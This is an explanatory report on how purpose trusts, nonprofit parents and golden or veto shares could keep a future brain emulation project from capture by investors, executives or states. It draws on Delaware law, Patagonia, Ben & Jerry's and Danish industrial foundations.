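# Trusts, nonprofit control and golden shares as ownership forms for a brain emulation project

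## What would a brain emulation project own, and who might capture it?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for copying a particular brain into software closely enough that the software behaves as that brain would. Nobody has yet done it for a human being, or in full for any animal. An organisation that succeeded would control skilled human minds that it could start, stop and duplicate, which no company has ever had. One way to hold such an organisation to its purpose is through its charter, the founding documents that set who holds which votes and how those rules can change. Lawyers have designed several kinds, including trusts that serve a purpose, companies with a charity as their parent, and special shares that give a government a veto. Whether any of them would keep the project to its purpose depends on what the project owns and who would want those assets.

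### How emulation works and how far it has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent survey of the field, distinguishes emulation from simulation. An emulation produces the same outputs as the original by running the same internal causes, whereas a simulation can produce them by any means. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent one, while an emulation of the writer would either recall the memory or report having none.

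Building an emulation takes three steps. First, researchers record neural activity, which requires a living brain. They insert electrodes into the tissue, or engineer neurons to glow when they fire and film them through a microscope. Second, they map the wiring, which destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image each one. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome. Third, programmers represent each neuron as an equation, join the equations according to the connectome, and adjust the numbers until the model's activity matches the recordings.

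Schons argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the main difficulty is measuring brains rather than computing hardware. A single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons but still has no good model, because nobody has the data to set the equations correctly. The survey's web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, reports that the best recordings cover roughly half of the worm's neurons and about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole.

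The field has moved fastest on fruit flies. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The 2025 preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, reported 166,691 neurons. A map of a female's brain and nerve cord had appeared in June (Neuroscience News, *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped*). In *A connectomics milestone* (2026), Januszewski and Jain, who worked on the male map at Google, still call modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain "out of reach".

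A map falls short of an emulation, as a dispute in 2026 showed. In March the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon's later technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something much more modest. A published model of about 140,000 simplified neurons sends signals through a handful of outgoing neurons to a ready-made virtual body, whose controllers can already make it walk. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, a charity that promotes emulation research, objects that with such a body even the output of a random generator could pass for fly behaviour. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly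 yet* adds that the demonstration left out the roughly 15,000 neurons of the nerve cord, which turn commands into leg movements. The critics are right about the word "upload". The 2026 maps now cover the nerve cord, but recordings of the same neurons at work are mostly missing.

The closest attempt at a human emulation that Schons describes is a 2024 run at Fudan University in China. It simulated 86 billion simplified neurons for about five minutes of biological time, at 1/120 of real speed, on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also run most AI). The team had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan. The Allen Institute, a brain research organisation in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years and a human one in a few decades.

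### The assets

A project that produced a human emulation would own or rent five valuable assets: a scanning plant, brain data, emulation software, computing contracts and the running emulations.

The plant is the most ordinary of these assets. A rival with enough money could build its own microscopes, slicing machines and the laboratories that feed them. Nobody could collect the same data twice, though, because scanning destroys the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that raw images of one human brain would fill 1 to 1.4 zettabytes, and a zettabyte is a billion terabytes. The finished map would be far smaller, and files of that kind spread easily once they are out. Google and its partners put the male fly map online for anyone to download, and software engineers immediately had it running the video game *Doom*, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous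 system*. That openness does no harm with a fly, but a single leak of the scan of a living person's mind would permanently end the owner's control, whatever the charter provided.

The software holds the neuron equations and the methods for fitting them to data. Much of its value depends on the knowledge of the people who wrote it, whom no company owns. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Computing contracts matter because a human brain model would need about 1 to 3 petabytes of fast memory. Schons estimates that this would take about 20,000 GPUs, even for very simple neurons. Running emulations might count as persons, so it is doubtful that anybody could lawfully own them.

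Control of this bundle could concentrate power by reducing the need for other people's cooperation. An employer, a ministry or an army normally depends on many people, each of whom took decades to train and can refuse an order or resign. A project with one good scan of a skilled engineer could run as many copies as it had computers for. Whoever held the operating passwords would decide what the copies worked on and when they stopped. The copies would start with the same training, loyalties and opinions, so at first a thousand of them would not offer the independent judgment of a thousand hired engineers.

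### The doubt about timing

Many people who follow AI think none of this will matter much, because emulation will arrive too late. Advocates of human emulation estimate that it is decades away, while many AI researchers expect AI to match human experts within years. Schons took up the subject hoping that emulation might make advanced AI safer, but is now less certain of that because AI is advancing so fast.

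AI could speed up emulation too, and already has. Automated tracing helped cut the cost of reconstructing one neuron from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. Sceptics answer that the remaining steps are physical, since tissue takes time to fix, slice and image however good the software is, and that a careful team would want to succeed with mice before it destroyed a human brain. A model whose wiring cannot change also cannot learn, and the rules by which synapses change over hours and days are among the least understood parts of the problem.

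At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, running one emulated mind on 20,000 GPUs would cost $40,000 an hour, and it might not run at full speed. If an AI system could do the same work on a few dozen chips, there would be little demand for copied engineers.

The sceptics are probably right about the order of arrival, and if they are, cheap labour is a weak reason to fear an emulation monopoly. There are other reasons to fear one. Some uses need a particular person's memories, secrets or authority over followers. Computing also gets cheaper, so a thousand copies that are too expensive to run in one decade may be affordable in the next. A late arrival would also make a charter harder to design, because its rules would have to survive thirty years of funding rounds, new directors and changes of government before the asset they protect existed.

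### Votes, money and the public benefit corporation

This report draws its company law from Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate. Shareholders own a company, but they elect a board of directors to manage it and appoint the chief executive. According to the lawyers Greco and Guarnera (2026), who summarise the case law in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation have a legal duty to seek to maximise its long-term value for shareholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end.

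Under the Delaware Code's *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights*, a company's charter may provide for classes of shares with full, limited or no voting powers. The open textbook H2O's *DGCL Sec. 151* gives the familiar example of a technology company whose founders hold shares with ten votes each, while the public's shares carry one vote or none. Such arrangements separate control rights from economic rights. Control rights are powers to elect directors, veto decisions or change the charter. Economic rights are claims on profits and on the proceeds of a sale.

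Suppose an emulation company is worth $1 billion and has 100 million shares, each with the same claim on profits. Two million are Class A shares with one vote each, and the other 98 million are Class B shares with no votes. The Class A holders own 2% of the company's value, or $20 million, but elect every director. The Class B holders, who own the other $980 million, cannot remove any of them. If a buyer later pays $3 billion for the whole company, the Class B holders receive $2.94 billion but will have had no say in choosing the board that agreed to the sale.

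Separating votes from money keeps control away from the people who supplied the money, but it also concentrates control in a small stake that its holder can sell, bequeath or lose. Anyone who acquires just over half of Class A controls the company with about 1% of its value. Purpose trusts, nonprofit parents and golden shares are different ways to settle who should hold Class A.

A share can even carry voting rights with almost no economic rights. In *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a class of stock that consisted of one $10 share. The share paid no dividends and gave no claim on the company's assets beyond the $10, but its holder elected one of the five directors. The court held that Delaware law permits stock with only voting rights, as well as stock with only property rights.

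A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names at least one specific public benefit. This form changes the directors' duties but not who holds the votes. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the public benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This duty lets directors put the mission ahead of profit but does not force them to, because a court will accept any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it.

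### Three kinds of capture

Capture here means gaining lasting power to direct the project against its stated purpose, with or without owning it. Investors, executives and states could each capture the project in a different way.

Investors would most likely capture the project when it ran short of cash. MPower Financing, a student-loan company and a Delaware public benefit corporation, came close to breaching the terms of its debts in early 2025. Two existing lenders offered new money. A committee of independent directors looked for alternatives, then accepted terms that allowed the lenders to raise their combined holding of the common stock from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, and the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed their claims in July 2026. Greco and Guarnera explain that the court held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to get the highest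 price when control changes hands. The plaintiffs challenged the search for a better price but not the directors' treatment of the public benefit, so the case did not test that treatment. Nothing in the case suggests that the lenders meant to turn MPower against its mission. But an emulation project would spend money on scanning for years before it earned any, and a similar shortage could give control of its board to whoever could provide cash at the time. Issuing non-voting shares would prevent this, provided that the lenders agreed to take them.

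An executive who gains control of a company may have started in a position of trust. In *Lehrman v. Cohen*, two families controlled Giant Food together and each chose two directors, while the holder of the $10 share chose a fifth to break ties. The share went to the company's lawyer, Joseph Danzansky, who elected himself the fifth director and served quietly for fourteen years. In October 1964 he and one family voted to give him a fifteen-year employment contract at $67,600 a year, with options on 25,000 shares, and the board made him president by three votes to two. He then gave up his seat and used the share to choose his successor on the board. The other family claimed that this broke the original bargain, but the appeal court did not rule on that claim. In an emulation company, the equivalent would be a guardian of the mission who becomes chief executive and still chooses the director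 with the casting vote. By then, that person might also control the passwords and have the loyalty of most of the few people able to run the system.

A state could capture the project without owning any shares. A human emulation would occupy roughly an entire data centre, and data centres need permits and grid connections. A ministry could offer to keep the site running in return for priority use of its capacity and a say in who passes the security checks. The directors might accept because the alternative is closure. A few years later, the ministry's work could fill most of the machines and its approved staff could hold most of the senior posts, although neither the ownership nor the charter would have changed. This example is invented, unlike the other two, but governments already have the powers it requires.

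### Three tests for an ownership form

These routes suggest three questions to ask about any charter: who can remove whom, who can change the rules, and who can enforce them. We can apply these questions to the billion-dollar company with two classes of shares, assuming it is also a public benefit corporation.

Removal is the simplest of these. The Class A holders can replace the directors, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. Charter details can slow this down. Delaware, for example, allows staggered boards, in which only some seats come up for election each year, and has a separate provision on when stockholders may dismiss a director, according to H2O's guide to the board rules. Nobody in the example can remove the Class A holders, which is the usual weak point of arrangements that concentrate votes in a trusted party.

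Under the Delaware Code, the board proposes a charter amendment and the stockholders vote on it, so neither can change the charter alone. In the example, Class A elects the board and also casts the votes, so it controls both steps, except that Delaware law gives even non-voting shares a vote on amendments that would worsen their own rights. Under the statute on public benefit corporations, deleting the public benefit takes no larger majority than any other amendment, so founders who want to require one must write it into the charter.

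The public benefit corporation is weakest in enforcement. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty, and together they must own at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Class B shares count towards the 2%, so in the example an investor with $20 million of non-voting stock could sue. The people the benefit is meant to serve could not, because under the Delaware Code the benefit does not give directors a duty to them. A person whose brain the company had scanned could not sue under this rule without buying shares. Outsiders might not learn that something had gone wrong, because the company must report on its public benefit only every two years and only to its stockholders, unless its charter requires more.

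### What existing organisations have chosen

The organisations now working on emulation have taken several legal forms. Eon Systems, for example, is a public benefit corporation. Its recruitment notice *Neuroscience Functional Recording Lead* (2025) offers staff equity and describes the mission as the "safe and scalable development of brain emulation technology to empower humanity". That mission is broad enough that Eon could claim almost any use of an emulation serves it. The venture firm Untapped Ventures has announced an investment in Eon and cites a goal of emulating a complete mouse brain within two years. Eon has not published how it divides votes between founders and investors.

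Carboncopies is a tax-exempt charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, according to Carboncopies Foundation's *Donate*, and volunteers do all its work. Its published spending includes an $857.14 upgrade to two servers. The Allen Institute is a much larger charity of the same legal type and gets most of its money from one fund. Schons describes E11 Bio as a nonprofit research organisation. E11 Bio developed a method of labelling neurons that makes them easier for software to trace.

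A university could also house a brain emulation project. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a project to model the human brain that belongs to a consortium of Stanford researchers, who plan to collect data over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about the model's usefulness and feasibility. The project relies on brain scanners that work from outside the skull and cannot pick out single neurons, so even a successful model would not be an emulation in the sense used here.

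No charter written for an emulation project is publicly known. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend that specialised start-ups and focused research organisations do the work, but they set aside ethical and social questions and do not discuss who should hold the votes. The charities among these groups have no shareholders whom a buyer could buy out, and none has yet had to raise the money for a human brain emulation. Eon can sell shares to raise that money, and its legal form alone would not stop a buyer from taking control.

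## How can a trust with a purpose but no beneficiaries control a company?

In the billion-dollar company described above, two million Class A shares elect every director. An individual owner could sell or bequeath those shares, but a trust can hold them for as long as the law allows, with written instructions on what purpose the votes should serve.

### Why courts wanted a beneficiary

In an ordinary trust, a settlor hands property to a trustee, who becomes its legal owner but must manage it for a beneficiary. A grandmother might transfer shares to her lawyer to hold for her grandson until he turns 25. The lawyer votes the shares and collects the dividends. If he keeps the dividends for himself, the grandson can sue him.

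English courts refused to recognise most trusts that nobody could sue to enforce. In the leading case, *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, a woman had left the residue of her estate to the bishop, to spend on whatever objects of "benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. Sir William Grant held in 1804 that these objects were wider than charity, and that a non-charitable trust needs a beneficiary: "There must be somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance." Lord Eldon upheld the decision in 1805, and the money went to her relatives. Charitable trusts are exempt from the rule because the Attorney General can sue on the public's behalf.

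The High Court later applied the rule to a trust meant to protect a company. In 1945 the Astor family put almost all the shares of *The Observer*, a London newspaper, into a trust whose purposes included good understanding between nations and the independence of newspapers. In *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952) the court held the trust invalid because nobody could enforce its purposes and they were too vague for a court to carry out.

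### The enforcer

Legislatures have since answered the first of those complaints about these trusts, called purpose trusts, by creating an enforcer, who can take the trustees to court if they neglect the purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), a trust for any declared purpose is valid if the purpose is "not impossible of attainment", even if it is not charitable and has no beneficiary. The trust's terms name the enforcer, and in the 2019 text of the Code, the Court of Chancery appoints one if nobody named is willing and able to serve. Delaware amended the section in 2025, as Northern Trust notes. In the version that Counsel Stack reproduces, people do not normally become beneficiaries just because the trust pays them. A trust could therefore pay for the care of a brain donor's family without giving them the right to sue over how the trust votes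 its shares.

Oregon wrote a purpose trust law specifically for businesses. Many American states copied their purpose trusts from a model law, the Uniform Trust Code, which suggests a limit of 21 years and lets a court hand back any property the purpose does not need. Those rules suit a fund for tending a grave better than a growing company. Even the states that dropped them had not specified how a trust should run a business, according to a report published by the Oregon State Bar (2025). Oregon's ordinary purpose trust still expires after 90 years (FindLaw, 2023).

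Oregon's stewardship trust, introduced in 2019, can last forever if its terms allow it. It has a trustee, a stewardship committee and an enforcer, and the Oregon Legislature's *ORS 130.193* (2019) bars anyone from holding two of these roles. A draft before the Oregon Legislature allowed the committee to vote the trust's shares and required it to report to the trustee and the enforcers every year. The Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill 2598* (2019) lets the appointed enforcer act in place of a beneficiary, with the rights of a qualified beneficiary, the class with the fullest rights to information and to a hearing in court.

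The Cayman Islands went further in 1997 with a law on "special trusts", usually called STAR trusts. These can serve people, purposes or both, with no time limit. Only an enforcer can sue, so a named beneficiary cannot unless the terms also make that person an enforcer. The law also deals with vagueness, the Astor family's other problem. An unclear purpose does not make a STAR trust void, because the terms can let someone decide what the purpose means, and otherwise the court can. At least one trustee must be a trust company licensed or registered in the islands, which gives the government there some say over who may serve.

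None of these laws settles by itself who can rewrite the purpose. In English law, the beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can end it and divide the property if they are all adults and all agree, whatever the settlor wanted. Nobody has that power over a purpose trust, so the purpose lasts longer and a drafting mistake is harder to repair. The settlor can reserve a power to amend the purpose, or give one to the trustees, the enforcer or an outsider, but the purpose hardly binds a trustee who can amend it without anyone else's consent.

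### Patagonia's two transfers

The best-known company under a purpose trust is Patagonia, an American maker of outdoor clothing. The family of its founder, Yvon Chouinard, owned it until September 2022. Patagonia's *Kicking off its next 50 years, the company is “going purpose”* (2022) reports that the family gave all the voting stock, 2% of the total, to the new Patagonia Purpose Trust, and all the non-voting stock, the other 98%, to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends its income on protecting nature. Each year Patagonia pays Holdfast the profit it does not reinvest, which it expected to be about $100 million.

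Fortune (2022) valued Holdfast's stake at around $3 billion. At that valuation, the trust's 2% is worth roughly $60 million, but it gives the trust complete control. The trust approves board appointments and changes to the charter. Holdfast has nearly all the economic rights but cannot elect any directors, so it cannot force a sale to raise money for its own projects.

Patagonia's announcement does not say who appoints the trustees, who can dismiss them or who the enforcer is. It says that the Chouinard family will guide the trust and, through it, elect and oversee the board. Family members also sit on that board and guide Holdfast's giving. The law firm Withers (2022) concluded that decisions about the company remain essentially with the founder and his family. The family therefore gave away its wealth but kept most of its power. That may suit a clothing company with an admired founder,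 but it is a poor model for a brain emulation project, because the public cannot check what happens when the family's successors disagree or lose interest.

### Veto shares

Steward ownership is the broader name for arrangements in which the people who run a business hold its votes but cannot sell the company for their own gain. A purpose trust is one way to arrange this. Another is to give an outside foundation a veto share, a small stake that lets it block a sale of the company or changes to the protected parts of the company's charter. Practitioners often call this a golden share, though that term more commonly refers to a share held by a government. Foundations can also own companies outright, but a veto share leaves daily control with the managers.

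The German search engine Ecosia adopted this form in 2018. Its two owners gave up the right to sell the company or take profits out of it. The Purpose Foundation, which promotes steward ownership, received a share with a veto over any attempt to restore those rights. In the usual version, the managers hold about 99% of the votes, the foundation holds the rest, and investors hold non-voting shares.

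At the emulation company, the managers would keep the Class A shares and a foundation would receive one extra share. The foundation could then block a sale even if a buyer offered $3 billion and everyone else accepted. Because it does not run the company, it needs few staff and can guard many companies at once. But it has no power over anything outside its list. If the managers set ten thousand copies of an engineer to work on their own political ambitions, the foundation could not stop them, because they would not be selling the company or amending its charter.

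The wording of the list also matters, because a merger can replace a charter without amending it. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a class of shareholders to vote on a merger that would eliminate their rights, because their charter gave them a vote on harmful changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Without those words they would probably have lost, as other shareholders had under a similar clause a decade earlier. An emulation company's list would also need to cover licences and asset transfers, because a buyer who obtained the brain scan would have little need for the company.

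### A promise without shares

Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker, shows what can happen when the people guarding a company's mission own no shares. Unilever, a British consumer goods group, bought the company in 2000 and promised to preserve its social mission, which included political campaigning. The merger agreement, which co-founder Ben Cohen (2022) attached to his *Declaration of Ben Cohen*, set up a board of eleven. Seven were independent directors who chose their own successors, and Unilever named one. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and could block marketing or new products that would damage the brand. Unilever's American subsidiary, Conopco, became the sole shareholder and promised to elect whomever the independent directors nominated and to remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked.

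Unilever's chief counsel at the time was confident that this would last. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock". The arrangement held most of the time. By the plaintiffs' account, the board prevented the closure of a Vermont plant and resisted cheaper ingredients. Relations broke down in 2021 over Ben & Jerry's decision to withdraw its products from the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever then sold the brand's rights there without the board's consent. The directors sued in July 2022 and settled in December, then sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked statements calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's.

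In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, and within days the new parent changed the rules for Ben & Jerry's board. One change, a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, disqualified three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). By late January six of the eight board members had gone. The plaintiffs argue that this amounted to removing the directors. Magnum says the changes are "wholly aligned with the merger agreement", in a statement quoted in VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum has also accused Mittal of abusive conduct. Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for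 defamation and alleges that they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights.

On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the agreement did not let the independent directors sue on the company's behalf, as Stempel (2026) reports in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*. The directors had argued that without this right, Unilever could break its promises unless it chose to sue itself. *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) reports that the judge acknowledged a tension between the board's authority and the limits on its power to sue, but found that the agreement listed the board's powers exhaustively. He allowed the directors to challenge the new eligibility rules, and claims over missed payments also survived.

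This result roughly follows a list at the back of the 2000 agreement that names who may enforce each clause. Individual directors may enforce the clause on appointments and removals, but nobody is listed for the clauses on the social mission and the brand. Food Online (2000) reported that two board members could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense if it violated the agreement. The agreement names two people with that right, but the right covers matters such as staff benefits, jobs and a $5 million venture fund, and several of those promises expired within five years.

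Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation. Cohen said the company added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments follow the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The new directors have experience in civil rights, free speech and environmental justice (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). They may defend the social mission vigorously, but their predecessors dispute the process that appointed them. Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum in December (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*).

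The seven independent directors would have been in a stronger position if a purpose trust had held one share with the sole right to elect them and a veto over changes to the rules for their seats. Magnum would have needed the trust's vote to impose a term limit. The trust could also have sued as a shareholder. In Delaware, any stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery for a quick ruling on who the lawful directors are. But Unilever controlled the budget and who served as chief executive, and the trust's share would not have changed that.

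### Removal, amendment and enforcement

Suppose a purpose trust takes over the emulation company's two million Class A shares. The trustees can replace the directors, which gives the company an effective way to remove them. Critics object that trustees who choose their own successors are accountable to nobody, and that over thirty years they could all come to serve themselves or a friendly chief executive. Magnum is right that a limit on total years of service is an ordinary safeguard. The merger agreement set no such limit for the independent directors, whose colleagues could renew their one-year terms indefinitely. The problem was that Magnum, as the owner, imposed the limit on its opponents in the middle of a lawsuit.

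An emulation trust should therefore have term limits from the start, and nobody should be able to change them for trustees already serving. The trust deed could let several unconnected bodies each appoint one trustee. It could also bar trustees from working for the company for some years after they leave, which would have kept Joseph Danzansky from moving from tie-breaking director to president of Giant Food. Outside appointers carry a risk too, because they may come to want something from the company, such as a university that wants time on its computers.

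Changes to the rules are harder to control because the rules are in two documents, the trust's terms and the company's charter. Even if the trust's terms were almost impossible to change, the trustees could still vote, as Class A holders, to amend the charter. Suppose the company ran short of money and a lender demanded three million new Class A shares. If the trustees agreed, the trust would go from holding all of the votes to holding 40%, though its purpose would be unchanged. The trust's terms should forbid the trustees to approve new voting shares, or to sell the trust's own, without the enforcer's consent.

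The enforcer is the weakest part of the design. Delaware law lets the settlor name almost anyone, including a friend of the trustees, and an enforcer with no money or information will rarely sue. The founders can set aside a legal fund at the start, name two enforcers who do not depend on the trustees for their posts, give them the right to inspect records showing which emulations are running and for whom, and require them to sue in defined cases. The trust could also bring a claim under Delaware's public benefit law, since its two million shares are exactly 2% of the total, the minimum for such a suit. If the company issued one more share to somebody else, the trust would fall below the threshold and need other shareholders to join the suit.

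Litigation would still be slow. The second Ben & Jerry's lawsuit was 21 months old when the judge narrowed it, and no trial had begun. A company can copy a brain scan in far less time, and removing the responsible trustee would not recover the copy. An enforcer is better suited to stopping slow changes, such as a sale of votes or a gradual turn towards one customer, than a theft.

### How to word the purpose

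A court also needs a purpose that it can apply. Even where vagueness does not make a trust void, judges tend to leave trustees alone if the wording gives no standard to measure them by. Eon Systems' mission to "empower humanity" would have this weakness as a purpose clause. So would this invented example:

> The trustees shall hold the shares so that the company develops brain emulation safely and for the benefit of humanity.

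Trustees could defend nearly anything under a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity. If they approved an exclusive contract to run copies of an engineer for one country's army, they could argue that a strong army keeps the peace. An enforcer who disagreed would have to ask a judge to decide what benefits humanity, which is much the same difficulty that Sir William Grant had with benevolence.

A careful lawyer might then overcorrect:

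> The trustees shall hold the shares so that the company emulates human brains from tissue imaged by electron microscopy, and uses the emulations only for research into dementia.

A judge could easily apply this clause, but it could fail in several ways. Switching to a better microscope would put the company in breach. A cure for dementia would leave the trust without a purpose, and a court would have to rewrite the clause or end the trust. Someone might even challenge the purpose in Delaware as impossible to attain, since nobody has emulated a human brain. Worse, the clause permits abuses its author never considered. The company could run a donor's emulation thousands of times, without rest or consent, and still comply as long as the work concerned dementia.

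A workable purpose clause would state the general aim in a sentence, then list a few duties that a judge could check from records. The duties could include never running an emulation without the recorded consent of the person scanned, and capping the share of computing that any one customer may use. The aim would guide the trustees in situations the founders did not foresee, and the duties would give the enforcer specific breaches to prove. The duties should apply to the company's conduct from its first scan, so that the trust has a function even if human emulation takes another fifty years or never arrives.

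## How have nonprofit owners fared at keeping control of companies?

A nonprofit parent is a charity or foundation that holds most of a company's votes. It can replace the chief executive and change what the company does, whereas a foundation with only a veto share can block a sale but can do neither of those things. Some nonprofit parents have controlled a large company for more than a century, so they have a record to examine. Few purpose trusts have owned one for long.

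### Votes without profits

A nonprofit parent may earn money from its company, but the people who run the parent may not keep any of it. Suppose a charity takes over the two million Class A shares of the emulation company. The charity's directors would elect the company's board, and the charity would receive 2% of any dividend to spend on its purposes. If a buyer paid $60 million for the shares, the money would go to the charity, and its directors could not take a cut. The buyer could still tempt them with jobs or prestige.

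*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) describes the most developed version of nonprofit control, the industrial foundation. A founder late in their career gives a foundation a controlling stake in a company, and Danish law makes the gift irrevocable. The founder picks the first board, which then usually chooses its own successors. Board members are 64 years old on average and earn a little more than $13,000 a year, with no bonuses or shares, and no outsider can vote them out. These foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including the shipping line Maersk and the brewer Carlsberg. The Carlsberg Foundation is unusual because the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints its entire board.

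Owners who answer to no shareholders need someone else to supervise them. Denmark has a regulator that checks whether a foundation obeys the law and its own charter. The regulator cannot interfere in business decisions, and it can replace directors only for gross violations. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent case, which involved a foundation set up to evade creditors. In the United States the supervisor is the state attorney general, whom a Pennsylvania judge in *In Re Milton Hershey School* called the "watch dog" of charitable trusts. An attorney general can demand records and ask a court to stop a transaction or remove trustees. The office has a public budget for this work, while the private enforcer of a purpose trust may have no budget. Two attorneys general later used this authority to negotiate terms with OpenAI. But the same office oversees thousands of charities, and most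 states elect their attorney general.

American founders can seldom copy the Danish model. Hansmann and Thomsen note that a 1969 tax law stops private foundations from owning more than 20% of a company's voting shares. Congress added an exception in 2018, but only for a foundation that owns all the voting stock and receives all the profits, which leaves nothing for outside investors. An American emulation project would therefore probably need a public charity as its parent.

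### What the Danish figures show

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 others, using data from 2003 to 2012. The foundation-owned companies had 817 employees on average and the others had 38, so the study also compared the foundation-owned companies with large firms and with family firms separately.

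Researchers estimated that 30% of foundation-owned firms survive past the age of 40, against 10% of other firms. Part of that gap arises because founders typically hand over a company when it is about 30 years old, so firms that failed young never had the chance to count as foundation-owned. But a gap remains among firms that reached 30. By the age of 60, 80% of the ordinary firms had closed or merged, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. When the researchers compared foundation-owned firms with family firms, a closer match, and allowed for size and profits, they found no statistically clear difference in how often the two groups closed or merged.

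Managers also stay longer under foundations. Hansmann and Thomsen studied 110 of the larger firms between 2003 and 2008 and found that about 6.5% replaced their chief executive each year, compared with a rate of 17% they cite for American companies. The low rate could mean that foundations are patient or that they are complacent. The larger study offers some evidence against complacency, because managers left foundation-owned firms more often after a loss-making year than they did comparable family firms.

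Earlier Danish studies found that foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as others. These studies may overstate their relative performance, because foreign buyers tend to take the most profitable of the other companies off the Danish stock exchange, which removes them from the comparison. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* reports that foundation-owned firms have cautious financing and somewhat weak financial performance relative to matched family firms.

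The most useful finding for someone drafting a charter is that companies sharing no more than two board members with their foundation earned 6.4% on their assets, while those sharing more earned 3.8%. Hansmann and Thomsen think this difference is too large to come from board structure alone. Profits were highest when one or two people sat on both boards, and lower when nobody did. They suggest that a foundation needs someone who knows what is happening in the company, but that a foundation board made up largely of the company's own directors ends up supervising itself.

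### Do foundations make companies last?

Founders give foundations companies that have already succeeded, and founders who plan for the long term are more likely to want a foundation. Thomsen and colleagues accept that a long-term outlook may lead to foundation ownership rather than result from it. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that foundations had owned the firms in their sample for a median of more than five decades, which is a long time for a founder's good management to sustain a company with a bad ownership structure.

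Denmark also came close to testing how foundation ownership works without an admired founder or a record of exceptional success to protect. A 1988 law let savings banks turn themselves into companies owned by new foundations. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009, and some of the failures in the financial crisis followed reckless lending. But the law also required more than half of each foundation's board to sit on the bank's board, so the banks may have failed because they lacked a founder or because nobody independent was watching them.

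Nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped finance the research. The original article omitted this, and Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed it in a *Corrigendum* (2019). The Carlsberg Foundation is funding a further study, described in its *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations*. The survival figures come from company registers and accounts that other researchers could check, so I would not discard them, but independent replication would be useful.

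### Novo Nordisk's owner steps in

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Through a subsidiary, it owns a little over 25% of the company's shares but holds more than 70% of the votes (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025). In 2025 the company was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. The board dismissed the chief executive in May, and by October the company's shares had fallen 36%. The foundation wanted most of the board to leave too, while the board preferred to add a few people and keep some continuity.

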